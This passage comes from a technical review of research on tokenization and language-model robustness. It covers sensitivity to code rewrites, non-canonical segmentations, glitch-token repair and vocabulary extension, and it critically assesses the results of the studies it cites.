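Li and colleagues checked whether each rewrite changed how the tokenizer split names, and found that answers changed more often when it did. For name rewrites, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B had a sensitivity of 10.57% when at least one name was split differently and 6.58% when none was. For spacing rewrites, the figures were 7.37% and 5.09%. The large Llama and DeepSeek models showed the same pattern.

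This is TokDrift's best evidence that segmentation matters, but Li and colleagues do not adjust for program length. A longer program contains more names, so it is more likely to have at least one that splits differently. It also has more places where the rewrite applies, and it is probably harder to begin with.

Changes in how names are split into tokens also cannot explain most of the changed answers. By the published counts, about two thirds of the answers that changed under spacing rewrites for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B came from programs in which every name was still split into the same tokens. In those programs, only the tokens right at the added spaces differed.

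Any change in how a name was split into pieces seems to have been enough to affect the output, whether it left more pieces or fewer. In the same model, sensitivity to name rewrites was 10.82% when names broke into more pieces and 11.43% when pieces joined into fewer, although the second group had only 105 programs.

### Differences from layer to layer

Li and colleagues also compared the internal vectors of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B before and after a rewrite. The model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates every token's vector. Wherever a rewrite had changed the tokens, they took the vector of the last affected token in the original and in the rewritten code, and computed the cosine similarity of the two. A similarity of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. For ".factorial", they compared "ial" in the original with " factorial" in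 the rewritten code.

The similarity between the two versions was almost 0 at the first layer, rose in the middle layers and fell again at the last. Li and colleagues conclude that the problem starts in the early embeddings, where the tokens do not match the units of the programming language. But low similarity at the first layer is expected for any two different tokens, whether or not the model handles them well. The rise in the middle layers suggests that the model largely recovers the shared meaning of the two versions.

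The similarity stayed low in the middle layers for only two rewrites, which added a space inside an empty pair of parentheses or between a closing parenthesis and a period. The first was also among the rewrites to which the models were most sensitive. The low similarity in the middle layers is more informative than the first-layer result because it shows that the model still represented the two versions differently after much more processing, though it does not show why.

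### Rare spacing and misleading names

One reason might be that programmers rarely write "( )". Li and colleagues searched GitHub, where much of the code in training data comes from, and found 144 million uses of "()" in Java but only 195,000 of "( )". For every spacing rewrite they could check, the new form was less common than the old one. So the cause could be a lack of training examples rather than the segmentation, as with rare words.

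Frequency does not perfectly predict sensitivity. Adding a space between a period and a name was also among the most disruptive changes, yet the search found this form 16% as often as the normal one in Java and 38% as often in Python. These percentages are probably far too high for actual code, because comments also contain a period, a space and a word wherever one sentence follows another.

Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, provide evidence for the familiarity explanation by removing spaces instead of adding them. They removed all optional indentation, spaces and line breaks from incomplete programs in Java, C++ and C#, and optional spaces from Python, then asked ten models to fill in the missing part. This shortened the input by about a quarter, so the tokens changed far more than in most TokDrift rewrites. But no model's accuracy fell by more than 4.2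 points in any language, and none of the drops was statistically significant. GPT-4o's accuracy on Python rose from 66.4% to 71.5%.

Google's Gemini 1.5 scored 67.9% on Java with normal formatting, 67.9% with all optional formatting removed, and 62.8% with only the line breaks removed. Pan and colleagues suggest that partly stripped code is rarer in training data than fully compact code. If segmentation were the main cause, removing all optional formatting should have lowered the score the most. However, Pan and colleagues compared only total scores, so many answers may have changed from right to wrong while as many changed from wrong to right.

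Models may also react to changes in naming style because the new names break convention, rather than because they are tokenized differently. Naming style doesn't affect how a program runs, but it carries meaning for readers. Java programmers use camelCase for variables and functions, a capital first letter for classes and all capitals for constants, so a variable in all capitals wrongly suggests a fixed value. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (2026) found that camelCase made up 78% of the names it counted in Java projects started in September 2025 that showed no sign of AI use, and 86% in those that did. A preference for familiar conventions would explain why TokDrift's models were less sensitive to swaps between camelCase and snake_case, the two ordinary styles for variables, than to the other name changes.

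Several rewrites also improved accuracy. Changing Java names to snake_case raised the average by 0.19 points, and changing Python names to camelCase raised it by 0.29. Adding a space after the period in Java code lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy by 6.33 points but raised that of the largest DeepSeek model by 2.07. These mixed results could mean that many answers were so close to the border between right and wrong that almost any edit might change the outcome. Comparing these rewrites with an irrelevant change, such as a reworded comment, would be useful, but TokDrift does not include such a comparison.

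### Code models without learned tokens

None of the nine models in *TokDrift* reads bytes directly, so the paper cannot show how much of the sensitivity would remain without a learned vocabulary. ByT5, which does read bytes, still loses accuracy on altered questions in *TokSuite*, which suggests that some of the sensitivity would remain.

Maliyawala and Lisal (2026), in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, trained a byte-level model and a BPE model, each with about 350 million parameters, on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order. A tenth of the data was code. The BPE model predicted all three kinds of text better, and its lead was largest on code, at 0.600 bits per byte against 0.656. That difference is 9.3%, compared with 4.9% on ordinary text. If learned tokens were especially bad for code, the gap should have been smallest there.

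The result depends on the length of the passages used for scoring. When Maliyawala and Lisal gave the BPE model longer passages than it had trained on, its BPB on code rose to 0.843, which would have made the byte-level model look better. They also trained each model only once and did not test altered programs. Their byte-level model would not be a perfect control for TokDrift, because it reads bytes in fixed groups of four, so one added space shifts every group after it.

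Li and colleagues recommend tokenizers that follow the grammar of programming languages. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar-Based Code Representation*, tested a related idea. They parsed Python programs into their grammatical structure and gave each grammar rule its own token, such as one for "a module contains a function definition". They still used BPE for names and text. They trained two existing models further on about 10 billion tokens of Python in this form, and separately on the same data as ordinary text.

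| Starting model | Data as ordinary text, HumanEval | Data as grammar rules, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 43.9% | 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 50.6% | 63.4% |

The gain from using grammar rules cannot come from preventing syntax errors, because the models trained on ordinary text made almost none either. Liang and colleagues think that the rules make small but important differences between programs easier to detect. For example, a change that affects one ordinary token may alter several grammar rules. Parsing should also remove the optional spaces that TokDrift adds, though Liang and colleagues did not test this. Their method changes much more than token boundaries, since it gives the model the structure of every program explicitly. Their results therefore show that a different representation can help, but not that badly placed boundaries limited the ordinary models.

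### Newer models

TokDrift's models date from 2023 and 2024. The closest test on later models is in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), where Spiess, Devanbu and Barr asked 14 models to predict the output of short Python functions. In one version, they replaced all the names in the code with names from popular Python projects, choosing common names more often. In another, they restructured the code, for instance by turning "for" loops into "while" loops.

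| Model | Original | New names | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 93.9% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 75.8% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 98.4% | 95.8% |

Segmentation is unlikely to have caused GPT-5.2's fall of over 23 points, although the fall looks like a far stronger version of TokDrift's result. The new names were common ones, which tokenizers tend to split into few pieces. They were also unrelated to what the functions did, so the renaming removed useful information as well as changing the tokens.

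GPT-5.2 also did much worse when the names stayed the same. Its score fell to 79.6% when Spiess and colleagues changed only the input values, and to 76.2% when they kept the original functions and inputs but added instructions about data types and errors to the prompt. The 99% score evidently depended on the exact form of the original test, so the fall after renaming is weak evidence about the effect of names and even weaker evidence about the effect of tokens. Gemini 3 Pro, which started from the same score, lost less than one point with the new names.

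Coding agents use tools to work through a task in many steps. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) found that they too are sensitive to how the surrounding code is structured, and that the ranking of models by robustness can change when the same models run in a different agent program. Each model's tokenizer stays the same in such a comparison, so it cannot explain the change in ranking.

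## Giving a model the same text in a different segmentation

TokDrift's rewrites change a program's text as well as its tokens, so either change could explain a different answer. Researchers can separate the two by leaving the text unchanged and giving the model a different sequence of tokens that spells it, so the text is just as rare as before. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) points out that paraphrases and reformatting lack this advantage because they change the text itself.

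A model trains on canonical tokenizations, so any other segmentation is unfamiliar to it, even when the words are common. If the model does worse with a new segmentation, the cause may be that the segmentation is bad or only that it is unfamiliar. An improvement is easier to interpret, because the new segmentation helped despite being unfamiliar.

### The segmentations of a word

Llama 2's tokenizer splits "Tokens" into "Tok" and "ens", but its vocabulary can also spell the word as "Tok", "en" and "s", as Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* The seven-rule tokenizer from the first section has ten ways to spell "newest":

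| Tokens | Segmentations |
|---|---|
| 1 | newest (canonical) |
| 2 | new + est |
| 3 | new + es + t, ne + w + est |
| 4 | new + e + s + t, ne + w + es + t, n + e + w + est |
| 5 | ne + w + e + s + t, n + e + w + es + t |
| 6 | n + e + w + e + s + t |

If a word has ten possible segmentations, two such words in a row have 100, and ten have ten billion. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) points out that a model can also produce a non-canonical sequence itself, because it generates its output one token at a time.

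### Accuracy on English benchmarks

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to answer users' requests. They ran the models on 20 benchmarks with the canonical tokenization and two alternatives.

For the random alternative, they split each canonical token into shorter vocabulary entries or left it whole, with every possibility equally likely. To achieve this, their program chooses each piece with probability proportional to the number of ways to finish the token after it. For example, the first piece of "newest" can be "n", "ne", "new" or the whole word. There are three ways to finish the word after each of the first three and one after the last, so the probabilities are 30%, 30%, 30% and 10%. For the character-level alternative, they made every character a separate token.

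The table shows the average share of its original score that each model kept.

| Model | Random segmentation | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These percentages of the original score make weak results look better than they are, because a model can score points by guessing. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most natural of four continuations, OLMo 2 fell from 68.0% to 28.2% when the text was split into single characters. That is 41% of its original score, but only 3.2 points above the 25% expected from guessing.

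Qwen still solved 78.8% of a set of school mathematics problems when they came one character at a time, compared with 87.3% with canonical tokens. A model can evidently recognise familiar words from token sequences it hardly ever saw in training. Zheng and colleagues also varied the segmentation by randomly skipping some merges, and found that models generally did worse as the pieces got smaller.

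These results do not show that fragmentation is harmless in training. The models had already learned most of these English words from their usual tokens and only had to recognise them in another form. When the tokenizer corpus leaves out a language, a model has to learn that language's words from small pieces.

### Tasks where another segmentation helps

Zheng and colleagues then designed four tasks on which they expected a different segmentation to help, and tested Llama 3.1 8B on them.

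| Task | New segmentation | Canonical score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | Single characters | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Find words whose initials spell a given string | Single characters | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choose the right description of a program | Single characters | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | Groups of three digits from the right | 36.5% | 70.2% |

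The largest gain was in arithmetic. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. Grouping from the right gives 8, 492, 079 and 913, which are the billions, millions, thousands and units. This nearly doubled the model's accuracy, even though it had trained on numbers grouped from the left. The result is strong evidence that the canonical segmentation was lowering the model's accuracy. But that segmentation comes from a hand-written pre-tokenization rule, so matching the tokenizer corpus to the model corpus would not have changed it.

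The explanation for the other gains is less certain. Zheng and colleagues suggest that single characters give the model more direct access to spelling. This makes sense for counting letters, but choosing a description of a program hardly depends on spelling. Single characters also don't help with every task that involves spelling. They lowered Llama's score by 15.3 points on CUTE, one of the 20 general benchmarks, which has tasks on the characters within words.

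Other segmentations also help with some individual problems. Jain and colleagues gave OLMo 2 7B several segmentations of each problem and counted it as solved if at least one led to a correct answer. On a set of programming tasks, the model solved some problems this way that it missed when they kept the canonical prompt and sampled several answers. On easy problems, however, changing the segmentation could lower the success rate.

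### Why base models do worse

When Zheng and colleagues gave requests split into single characters to base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama, which had only learned to continue text and had no instruction tuning, the replies were mostly gibberish. At most 32% of the words were among the 10,000 most common in English. One reply to a request for a recipe began "I aam glade tio hear tio hear", which suggests that the model could partly interpret the request but could not write a normal answer.

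To test whether base models fail to recognise words split into single-character tokens, the researchers asked the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B to repeat such words. The base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%. They then showed each model a misspelled word in its usual tokens beside the correct word in single-character tokens, and asked which was misspelled. The base model chose correctly 48.2% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 55.8%, both close to the 50% expected from guessing.

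Zheng and colleagues conclude that base and instruction-tuned models both process the words correctly but treat the unusual tokens as spelling mistakes. A base model continues the text in the same style, so it produces more apparent mistakes. An instruction-tuned model has learned to reply in normal English whatever the request looks like.

Their training experiments support this explanation. They fine-tuned a small Llama base model on requests and replies, which taught it to cope with single characters. When they removed the markers that separate the request from the reply, the share of common words in its output fell from 79% to 7%. When they kept the markers but replaced each request with the beginning of its reply, the share was 18%. The model apparently has to learn that the reply is a separate turn and need not imitate what came before.

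Jain and colleagues followed OLMo 2 through its training and found a similar jump. Its success on the programming tasks with other segmentations rose gradually during initial training and then sharply with instruction tuning. Its success with canonical tokens also rose at those times, so much of the improvement may be due to a general increase in ability. During training, the model's internal vectors for canonical and other segmentations of the same prompt became more alike in every layer the researchers examined except the last, where the average difference grew.

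### Uneven robustness across languages

Most of this evidence is about English. Zheng and colleagues ran two Chinese tests on Qwen2.5, which lost only two to four points when each Chinese character became a separate token. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) covers 27 languages and six tasks, which involve mathematics, reading comprehension, science questions, general knowledge and choosing the best continuation of a text. The table shows the average share of its score that each model lost.

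| Model | Canonical score | Loss, random segmentation | Loss, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9% | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.7% | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.4% | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B, the one model in both studies, lost about twice as much performance here as in English. The studies used different tasks and sampled segmentations differently, so language may not explain the whole gap. But Ghosh and Jyothi also compared languages on the same science questions and found that as the tokens got smaller, accuracy stayed fairly stable in English and dropped much further in languages such as Basque and Hungarian.

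They link these differences to fragmentation. For four languages, they predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly in a new segmentation, using the equation

log-odds of a correct answer = *a* + *b* × correct with canonical tokens + *c* × canonical tokens per word

where "correct with canonical tokens" is 1 if the model had answered the question correctly in its usual form and 0 if not. A negative *c* means that questions the tokenizer already fragments more are more fragile.

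| Language | *c* | Odds multiplied by, for each additional token per word |
|---|---|---|
| English | −1.11 | 0.33 |
| Chinese | −0.97 | 0.38 |
| Italian | −0.15 | 0.86 |
| Basque | −0.14 | 0.87 |

The effect is large in English and Chinese but slight in Italian and Basque, and the only reported significance level is for English (*p* = 0.021). Word rarity is again a possible confound. Each question keeps its text when its segmentation changes, but the equation compares different questions, and those with more tokens per word probably contain rarer words. Including the canonical answer only partly solves this problem.

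The most fragmented languages also don't fit the pattern. Qwen's tokenizer already splits Gujarati almost into single characters, so an average sentence has only about 13 possible segmentations, compared with roughly 10⁶⁰ for Gemma's. Ghosh and Jyothi therefore left Gujarati and several similar languages out of their main results. When the Gujarati science questions were split into single characters, Qwen fell from 54.3% to 52.8%, while Gemma fell from 60.8% to 50.3%. Because Qwen's tokenizer had left little to split, its smaller loss doesn't show that its tokenizer is better.

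A new segmentation usually makes the input longer, and the extra length could itself lower accuracy. To check this, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the science questions with sequences at most 5% longer than the canonical ones. Accuracy fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian and from 66.9% to 62.5% in Hindi, but only from 88.0% to 87.9% in English. The average drop over 24 languages was 2.8 points, so length cannot fully explain the loss of accuracy. These scores appear to be Qwen's. Qwen lost 6.5 points with unrestricted random segmentations, but those also changed more of the tokens.

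Ghosh and Jyothi acknowledge that they have not separated the effects of the vocabulary, the amount of training text and other differences between languages. They also present fine-tuning on varied segmentations as a remedy, but their evidence for this is weak. After Qwen trained on 30 copies of each English question in different segmentations, its average accuracy over all languages rose from 78.3% to 81.8% with canonical tokens and from 71.8% to 74.8% with random ones. The share of accuracy it lost with random tokens hardly changed (8.5% before fine-tuning and 8.6% after), so the model got better at the questions without becoming less sensitive to segmentation. Varying the segmentation from the start of training seems to work better. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026), a small model trained this way was substantially more accurate on non-canonical input than one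 trained only on canonical tokens.

### Deleting the merge rule of a bad token

If a token is the problem, another segmentation should help even though it is unfamiliar to the model. Tang and colleagues tested this in *GlitchPatch* on the tokens that fail GlitchQuiz, meaning the model cannot repeat the string, spell it or count its characters.

The first attempted fix was to delete the merge rule that produces each flagged token, so that the tokenizer would leave its parts separate. This repaired 36.8% of the flagged tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and 40.7% in Qwen3.8-27B, but it also caused failures in 9.7% and 6.5%, respectively, of the tokens that had worked before. Because working tokens far outnumbered flagged ones, total failures rose in both models.

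The token "rastructure" in Qwen's vocabulary shows why. It is a leftover from building a longer word:

1. One merge rule joins two shorter tokens into "rastructure".
2. A later rule joins "Inf" and "rastructure" into "Infrastructure".

Qwen mishandles "rastructure" but has no trouble with "Infrastructure". Without the merge rule that forms "rastructure", the later rule that uses it to build "Infrastructure" can't apply. "Infrastructure" then becomes three tokens, and the model fails the test on it. Similarly, if the rule for "new" were deleted from the seven-rule tokenizer, "newest" would split into "ne", "w" and "est".

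Deleting more rules, so that flagged tokens break into smaller parts, did not consistently help. Deleting rules one level further lowered the repair rate to 33.1% for Llama and raised it to 44.2% for Qwen, while the damage to other tokens increased in both models.

### Searching for a replacement sequence

GlitchPatch leaves the merge rules alone. It lets the tokenizer finish its work, looks for flagged tokens in the result, and replaces each with a stored sequence of other tokens that spells the same string. "Infrastructure" therefore still forms as usual. The search for replacements has four steps:

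1. GlitchPatch looks for sequences of unflagged tokens that spell the string using at most eight additional tokens. These can include tokens that played no part in building the flagged one.
2. It ranks the sequences by how often their tokens, and pairs of neighbouring tokens, fail in a few extra prompts. It keeps the best eight.
3. It puts each of these into complete prompts. A sequence must pass one test each of repetition, spelling and counting, and then gets a score on 12 further prompts.
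4. It tests the sequence with the highest score on four new prompts, and stores it only if it passes all four. Otherwise the original token stays.

The score in the third step is

utility = (newly passed ÷ 12) − 2 × (newly failed ÷ passed before) − 0.02 × (added tokens ÷ 8)

Suppose the model passes four of the 12 prompts with the original token. With one three-token replacement, it passes seven more but fails one of the original four, so the replacement's utility is 7/12 − 2 × 1/4 − 0.005 = 0.08. With another three-token replacement, it passes six more and still passes the original four, which gives a utility of 6/12 − 0.005 = 0.50. GlitchPatch ranks the second replacement higher, and it rejects any replacement with a utility of 0.05 or less.

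Tang and colleagues tested the method on ten models, using different prompts from those in the search. GlitchQuiz had flagged between 11.86% and 19.50% of each vocabulary. The last column covers only tokens that failed the repetition task.

| Model | Flagged tokens | Share of vocabulary | Repaired | Repaired, repetition only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22,026 | 17.17% | 85.0% | 81.8% |
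| Llama 3.1 70B | 15,878 | 12.38% | 91.0% | 89.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 36,045 | 13.75% | 89.0% | 87.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 48,287 | 18.42% | 80.5% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 29,451 | 11.86% | 87.5% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 31,040 | 12.50% | 85.5% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 35,261 | 14.20% | 83.5% | 79.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 6,240 | 19.50% | 81.5% | 77.9% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20,444 | 13.20% | 83.0% | 81.0% |
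| DeepSeek-VL2 | 20,426 | 15.80% | 84.5% | 81.1% |

GlitchPatch had an average repair rate of 85.10%, while the best of three earlier methods, all of which intervene inside the model, repaired 70.73%. GlitchPatch reduced the average share of the vocabulary that failed from 14.88% to 2.27%. No unflagged token got worse in this test, because GlitchPatch replaces only flagged tokens.

The repairs also worked on other tasks. For five of the models, Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 flagged tokens per model and used them in three kinds of prompt.

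| Task | Original | With GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about something with the string in its name | 43.7% | 69.3% |
| Copy a sentence that contains the string | 39.5% | 65.7% |
| Complete a program that uses the string as a name | 52.6% | 68.3% |
| Average | 45.2% | 67.8% |

The effect is much smaller on ordinary questions. Only 1.5% of the items in four standard benchmarks contained a token that GlitchPatch replaces. In those 489 cases, five wrong answers became right and two right answers became wrong.

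### What a repair shows about the cause

If a model fails a task but succeeds when the same string is segmented differently, it must have been able to do the task with that string, and the failure depended on the particular token. This counts against the idea that such strings are too obscure for the model, or that it can't count characters at all.

However, an improvement after replacing a token with shorter ones does not show that the original token was under-trained. Shorter tokens can make spelling and counting easier even for words the model has learned well, as Llama's improvement in counting letters suggests. The replacement may therefore give the model spelling information that a well-trained embedding lacks. Repairs of repetition failures are better evidence of a faulty token, because repeating a string depends less on information about its letters. The average repair rate for these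 failures was still 82.24%.

The choice of replacement matters a great deal, and many replacements bring difficulties of their own. Tang and colleagues tried some simple rules on three models, again replacing only the flagged tokens. Splitting each flagged token into the two parts that BPE had joined repaired 38% to 44%, although some of those parts were themselves flagged. Splitting into single characters or bytes repaired at most 54%, even with no limit on length. If a bad embedding were the only problem, nearly any sequence of well-trained tokens should have worked.

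Part of GlitchPatch's success may also come from having several attempts. In Qwen3.8, testing only the top-ranked sequence repaired 71.8% of flagged tokens, compared with 87.5% for the best of eight. If the model was already close to the right answer, one of eight small changes to the input might be enough to produce it. The separate test prompts make lucky passes less likely, but a useful control would be to run the same search on well-trained tokens that fail some harder task. If it repaired those just as often, the repairs would be weak evidence about glitch tokens in particular.

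A failed repair doesn't rule out a problem with the token either. In Qwen3.8, 5.0% of the flagged tokens have no possible replacement, typically because they are single bytes or other short units. Another 5.6% have candidates, but none scored high enough.

### Tokens that hold part of a character

Tokens that the model has seen often in training can also cause trouble. Byte-level BPE ignores character boundaries, so it may create tokens that contain only part of a character. For example, the Chinese character 命 ("life") is encoded as the bytes 229, 145 and 189. *Delta Tokenizer* (2026) describes how the last byte of such a character may become part of the next token, depending on the neighbouring characters.

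Jang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, looked for pairs of incomplete tokens that form valid text when joined but are unlikely to have appeared together in training. One example is "ट能", a Hindi letter followed by a Chinese character. In UTF-8, ट is E0 A4 9F and 能 is E8 83 BD. Qwen2.5's tokenizer splits the six bytes into "E0 A4" and "9F E8 83 BD", so the second token contains the last byte of ट and all of 能.

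That second token probably comes from the common Chinese word 功能 ("function"), whose first character also ends in the byte 9F. If so, in training it nearly always completed a Chinese character rather than a Hindi letter. When the researchers asked what "ट能" means, Qwen described a broken character followed by a Korean syllable. It identified the Hindi letter correctly when they put the letter's last byte in a separate token.

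Jang and colleagues tested five models whose vocabularies contain between 1,222 and 2,956 incomplete tokens. To keep under-trained tokens out of the comparison, they ranked each vocabulary by Land and Bartolo's indicators and discarded the half that looked less trained. They combined the remaining incomplete tokens into at most 100 pairs per model, each mixing two scripts. They put each pair into four prompts that require the model to repeat it, and counted a failure only if the model got it wrong in all four.

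They compared these pairs with pairs of complete tokens that looked about equally well trained. They also retested the original phrases in a segmentation that keeps the bytes of different characters apart.

| Model | Incomplete tokens | Complete tokens | Same phrases, segmented otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
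| Mistral Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The comparison with complete tokens is only suggestive because those pairs spell different strings, which may be easier to repeat. The last column avoids this problem by keeping the string the same and changing only its segmentation. Failures fell by 35% to 98% in four of the five models, even though the new segmentation has more tokens than the canonical one and the tokenizer never produces it. For these phrases, the canonical segmentation caused most of the failures in Llama, Qwen and Mistral Nemo, and some of those in EXAONE.

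Command R is an unexplained exception. Of its 100 phrases, 81 combine Hebrew and Korean, so Jang and colleagues tested 38 such phrases on Llama 3.1. Llama failed on 32 with canonical tokens and on 20 with the alternative tokens, which suggests that the combination of languages does not explain Command R's result. The researchers think Command R's much larger vocabulary may have affected how well it learned its tokens.

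People seldom type a Hindi letter directly before a Chinese character, so these failures are probably rare in ordinary text. They could still matter for usernames or database entries that a model has to copy exactly. More training on each token would not necessarily help, because the weakness is in combinations of tokens that the model never saw. Jang and colleagues recommend keeping incomplete tokens out of the vocabulary, for example by forbidding merges that cross the boundary between two characters.

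## Changing the tokenizer after training, or doing without one

GlitchPatch replaces bad tokens but leaves the vocabulary and the model unchanged. Developers can also add tokens to a trained model, move it to a different tokenizer, or build a model that takes bytes as input. Each remedy is also an experiment, because if a mismatched tokenizer makes a model worse at Nepali or misspelled text, removing the mismatch should make it better. But most remedies also involve more training, which could improve the model by itself. The most useful studies therefore include a model that had the same extra training but kept its old tokenizer.

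### Adding tokens for a new language

Vocabulary extension usually takes three steps:

1. Developers split text in the target language with the old tokenizer and continue BPE from there. The new merge rules go after the existing ones, so every new token consists of old tokens.
2. They give each new token a starting embedding, typically the mean of the embeddings of its old pieces.
3. They train the model further on text that contains the new tokens.

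Suppose the road-building firm from the first section adds "wider" to its seven-rule tokenizer, which used to split the word into five letters. The new token's starting embedding is the mean of the rows for w, i, d, e and r. If the firm also added "weird", that token would start with the same embedding, because the mean ignores the order of the pieces. Only further training could separate the two. *AdaptiVocab* (2025) therefore weights the pieces by position. It gives the last piece the most weight in the input table, since the next token has to continue from that piece. The first piece gets the most weight in the output table, which makes the model more likely to produce the whole token.

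*In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (Smith, Dakhran and colleagues, 2026) describes how Liquid AI roughly doubled the vocabulary of LFM2-8B-A1B, a model meant to run on phones and laptops, from 65,000 to 128,000 entries. The same text now takes 2.4 times fewer tokens in Hindi, 2.6 times fewer in Vietnamese and 4.0 times fewer in Thai. The company first trained only the new embeddings, on 600 billion tokens, and then the whole model on another 400 billion. The language scores below come from a translated multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%.

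| Test | Old tokenizer | New tokenizer, no training | New embeddings trained | Whole model trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight benchmarks | 44.7 | 38.9 | 43.7 | 48.3 |
| Hindi | 32.0 | 26.2 | 33.8 | 39.6 |
| Vietnamese | 35.8 | 25.6 | 38.8 | 47.4 |
| Indonesian | 41.9 | 34.0 | 40.2 | 51.0 |
| German | 56.1 | 53.5 | 55.3 | 57.2 |

The languages that the old tokenizer had fragmented gained most, as expected if fragmentation had held them back. However, Smith and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same text with the old tokenizer, and they acknowledge that the extra training may explain the rise in the average. The fourth column supports that explanation. By then the new embeddings had been trained on 600 billion tokens, mostly in the fragmented languages, yet Hindi and Vietnamese were only two to three points above their starting scores and Indonesian was slightly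 below. The large gains came when the whole model trained on multilingual text, and it would probably have learned a lot from that text with the old tokens too. This isn't conclusive, since a frozen model may be unable to make full use of new tokens.

The clearer benefit is speed. Smith and colleagues estimate that the model generates Hindi, Vietnamese, Bengali and Thai 2.2 to 3.7 times faster per character on the devices they tested. English generation becomes up to 9% slower, because the larger output table makes every token take longer to generate.

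Extending the vocabulary can also damage a model in ways that some tests don't detect. When the team trained the old embeddings along with the new ones in the first stage, the model scored 1.8% on a set of programming tasks, compared with 43.9% when the old embeddings stayed fixed. It scored 61.3% on a standard English multiple-choice test in both cases.

### A control with the old tokenizer

Chaudhary (2026), in *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer*, ran the missing control for Nepali and also found that new merge rules alone can do little for the language in Llama 3. The model's pre-tokenization rule defines a word as a run of letters, but Unicode classifies the vowel signs of Devanagari, the script of Nepali and Hindi, as marks. Each vowel sign therefore starts a new chunk, and merges cannot join chunks. For example, the rule splits the two words for "government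 of Nepal" into six chunks.

Llama 3's tokenizer needs 2.58 times as many tokens for Nepali as for English. Because of this boundary problem, adding merges alone cannot bring the ratio below 2.19. Most of the excess therefore comes from a hand-written rule, and training the tokenizer on a better corpus would not remove it. Changing the rule alone doesn't help either, because the old merges still produce the old pieces. Changing the rule and adding 32,000 merges lowers the ratio to 1.01.

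Chaudhary then trained three versions each of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B on the same 1 GB of Nepali and 1 GB of English. The table gives the ratio of Nepali to English tokens and the bits per byte (BPB) on new Nepali text.

| Version | Llama, ratio | Llama, BPB | Qwen, ratio | Qwen, BPB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 2.58 | 0.766 | 4.42 | 0.852 |
| Old tokenizer | 2.58 | 0.471 | 4.42 | 0.501 |
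| New merges | 2.2 | 0.483 | 2.2 | 0.561 |
| New rule and new merges | 1.01 | 0.509 | 1.01 | 0.570 |

The models that kept the old tokenizer predicted Nepali best. The further training therefore produced all of the fall from 0.766 to 0.509, and the new tokens made that fall smaller. Without the old-tokenizer models for comparison, the fall would have seemed to come from the new tokens.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the new tokens, because a model that encodes the same text in fewer tokens takes fewer training steps. For Llama, the version with the old tokenizer trained on 418 million tokens, the one with only new merges on 386 million, and the one with the new rule on 286 million. Chaudhary repeated part of the data so that the new-rule version took as many steps as the one with only new merges. The new-rule version then overtook the other on Qwen, but it still trailed the old tokenizer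 by 0.049 on Qwen and 0.024 on Llama.

More training might close the gap. None of these runs reached 0.6 billion tokens, whereas Dagan and colleagues found that a model needed about 50 billion to recover from a change of tokenizer. A higher learning rate also halved the remaining gap on Qwen. Chaudhary cites an experiment in which the wider pre-tokenization rule lowered Nepali BPB by 4.4% in small models trained from scratch, so the old segmentation seems to hurt models that learn Nepali from the beginning. But once a model has learned the old tokens, replacing them initially hurts more than the better segmentation helps.

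### Moving a model to another tokenizer

Extension keeps the old vocabulary and adds to it. Tokenizer transfer replaces it, which is harder because the new tokens may have little to do with the old ones. Minixhofer, Ponti and Vulić (2024), in *Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer*, set out to do this without any further training of the language model. They trained a hypernetwork, a separate network that produces the embeddings:

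1. It receives a new token as the sequence of old tokens that spell it, together with their embeddings.
2. It turns this sequence into one input embedding and one output embedding for the new token.
3. During training, each step uses a different, randomly generated tokenizer. The training procedure adjusts the hypernetwork so that the language model, which stays fixed, predicts text well with the new embeddings.

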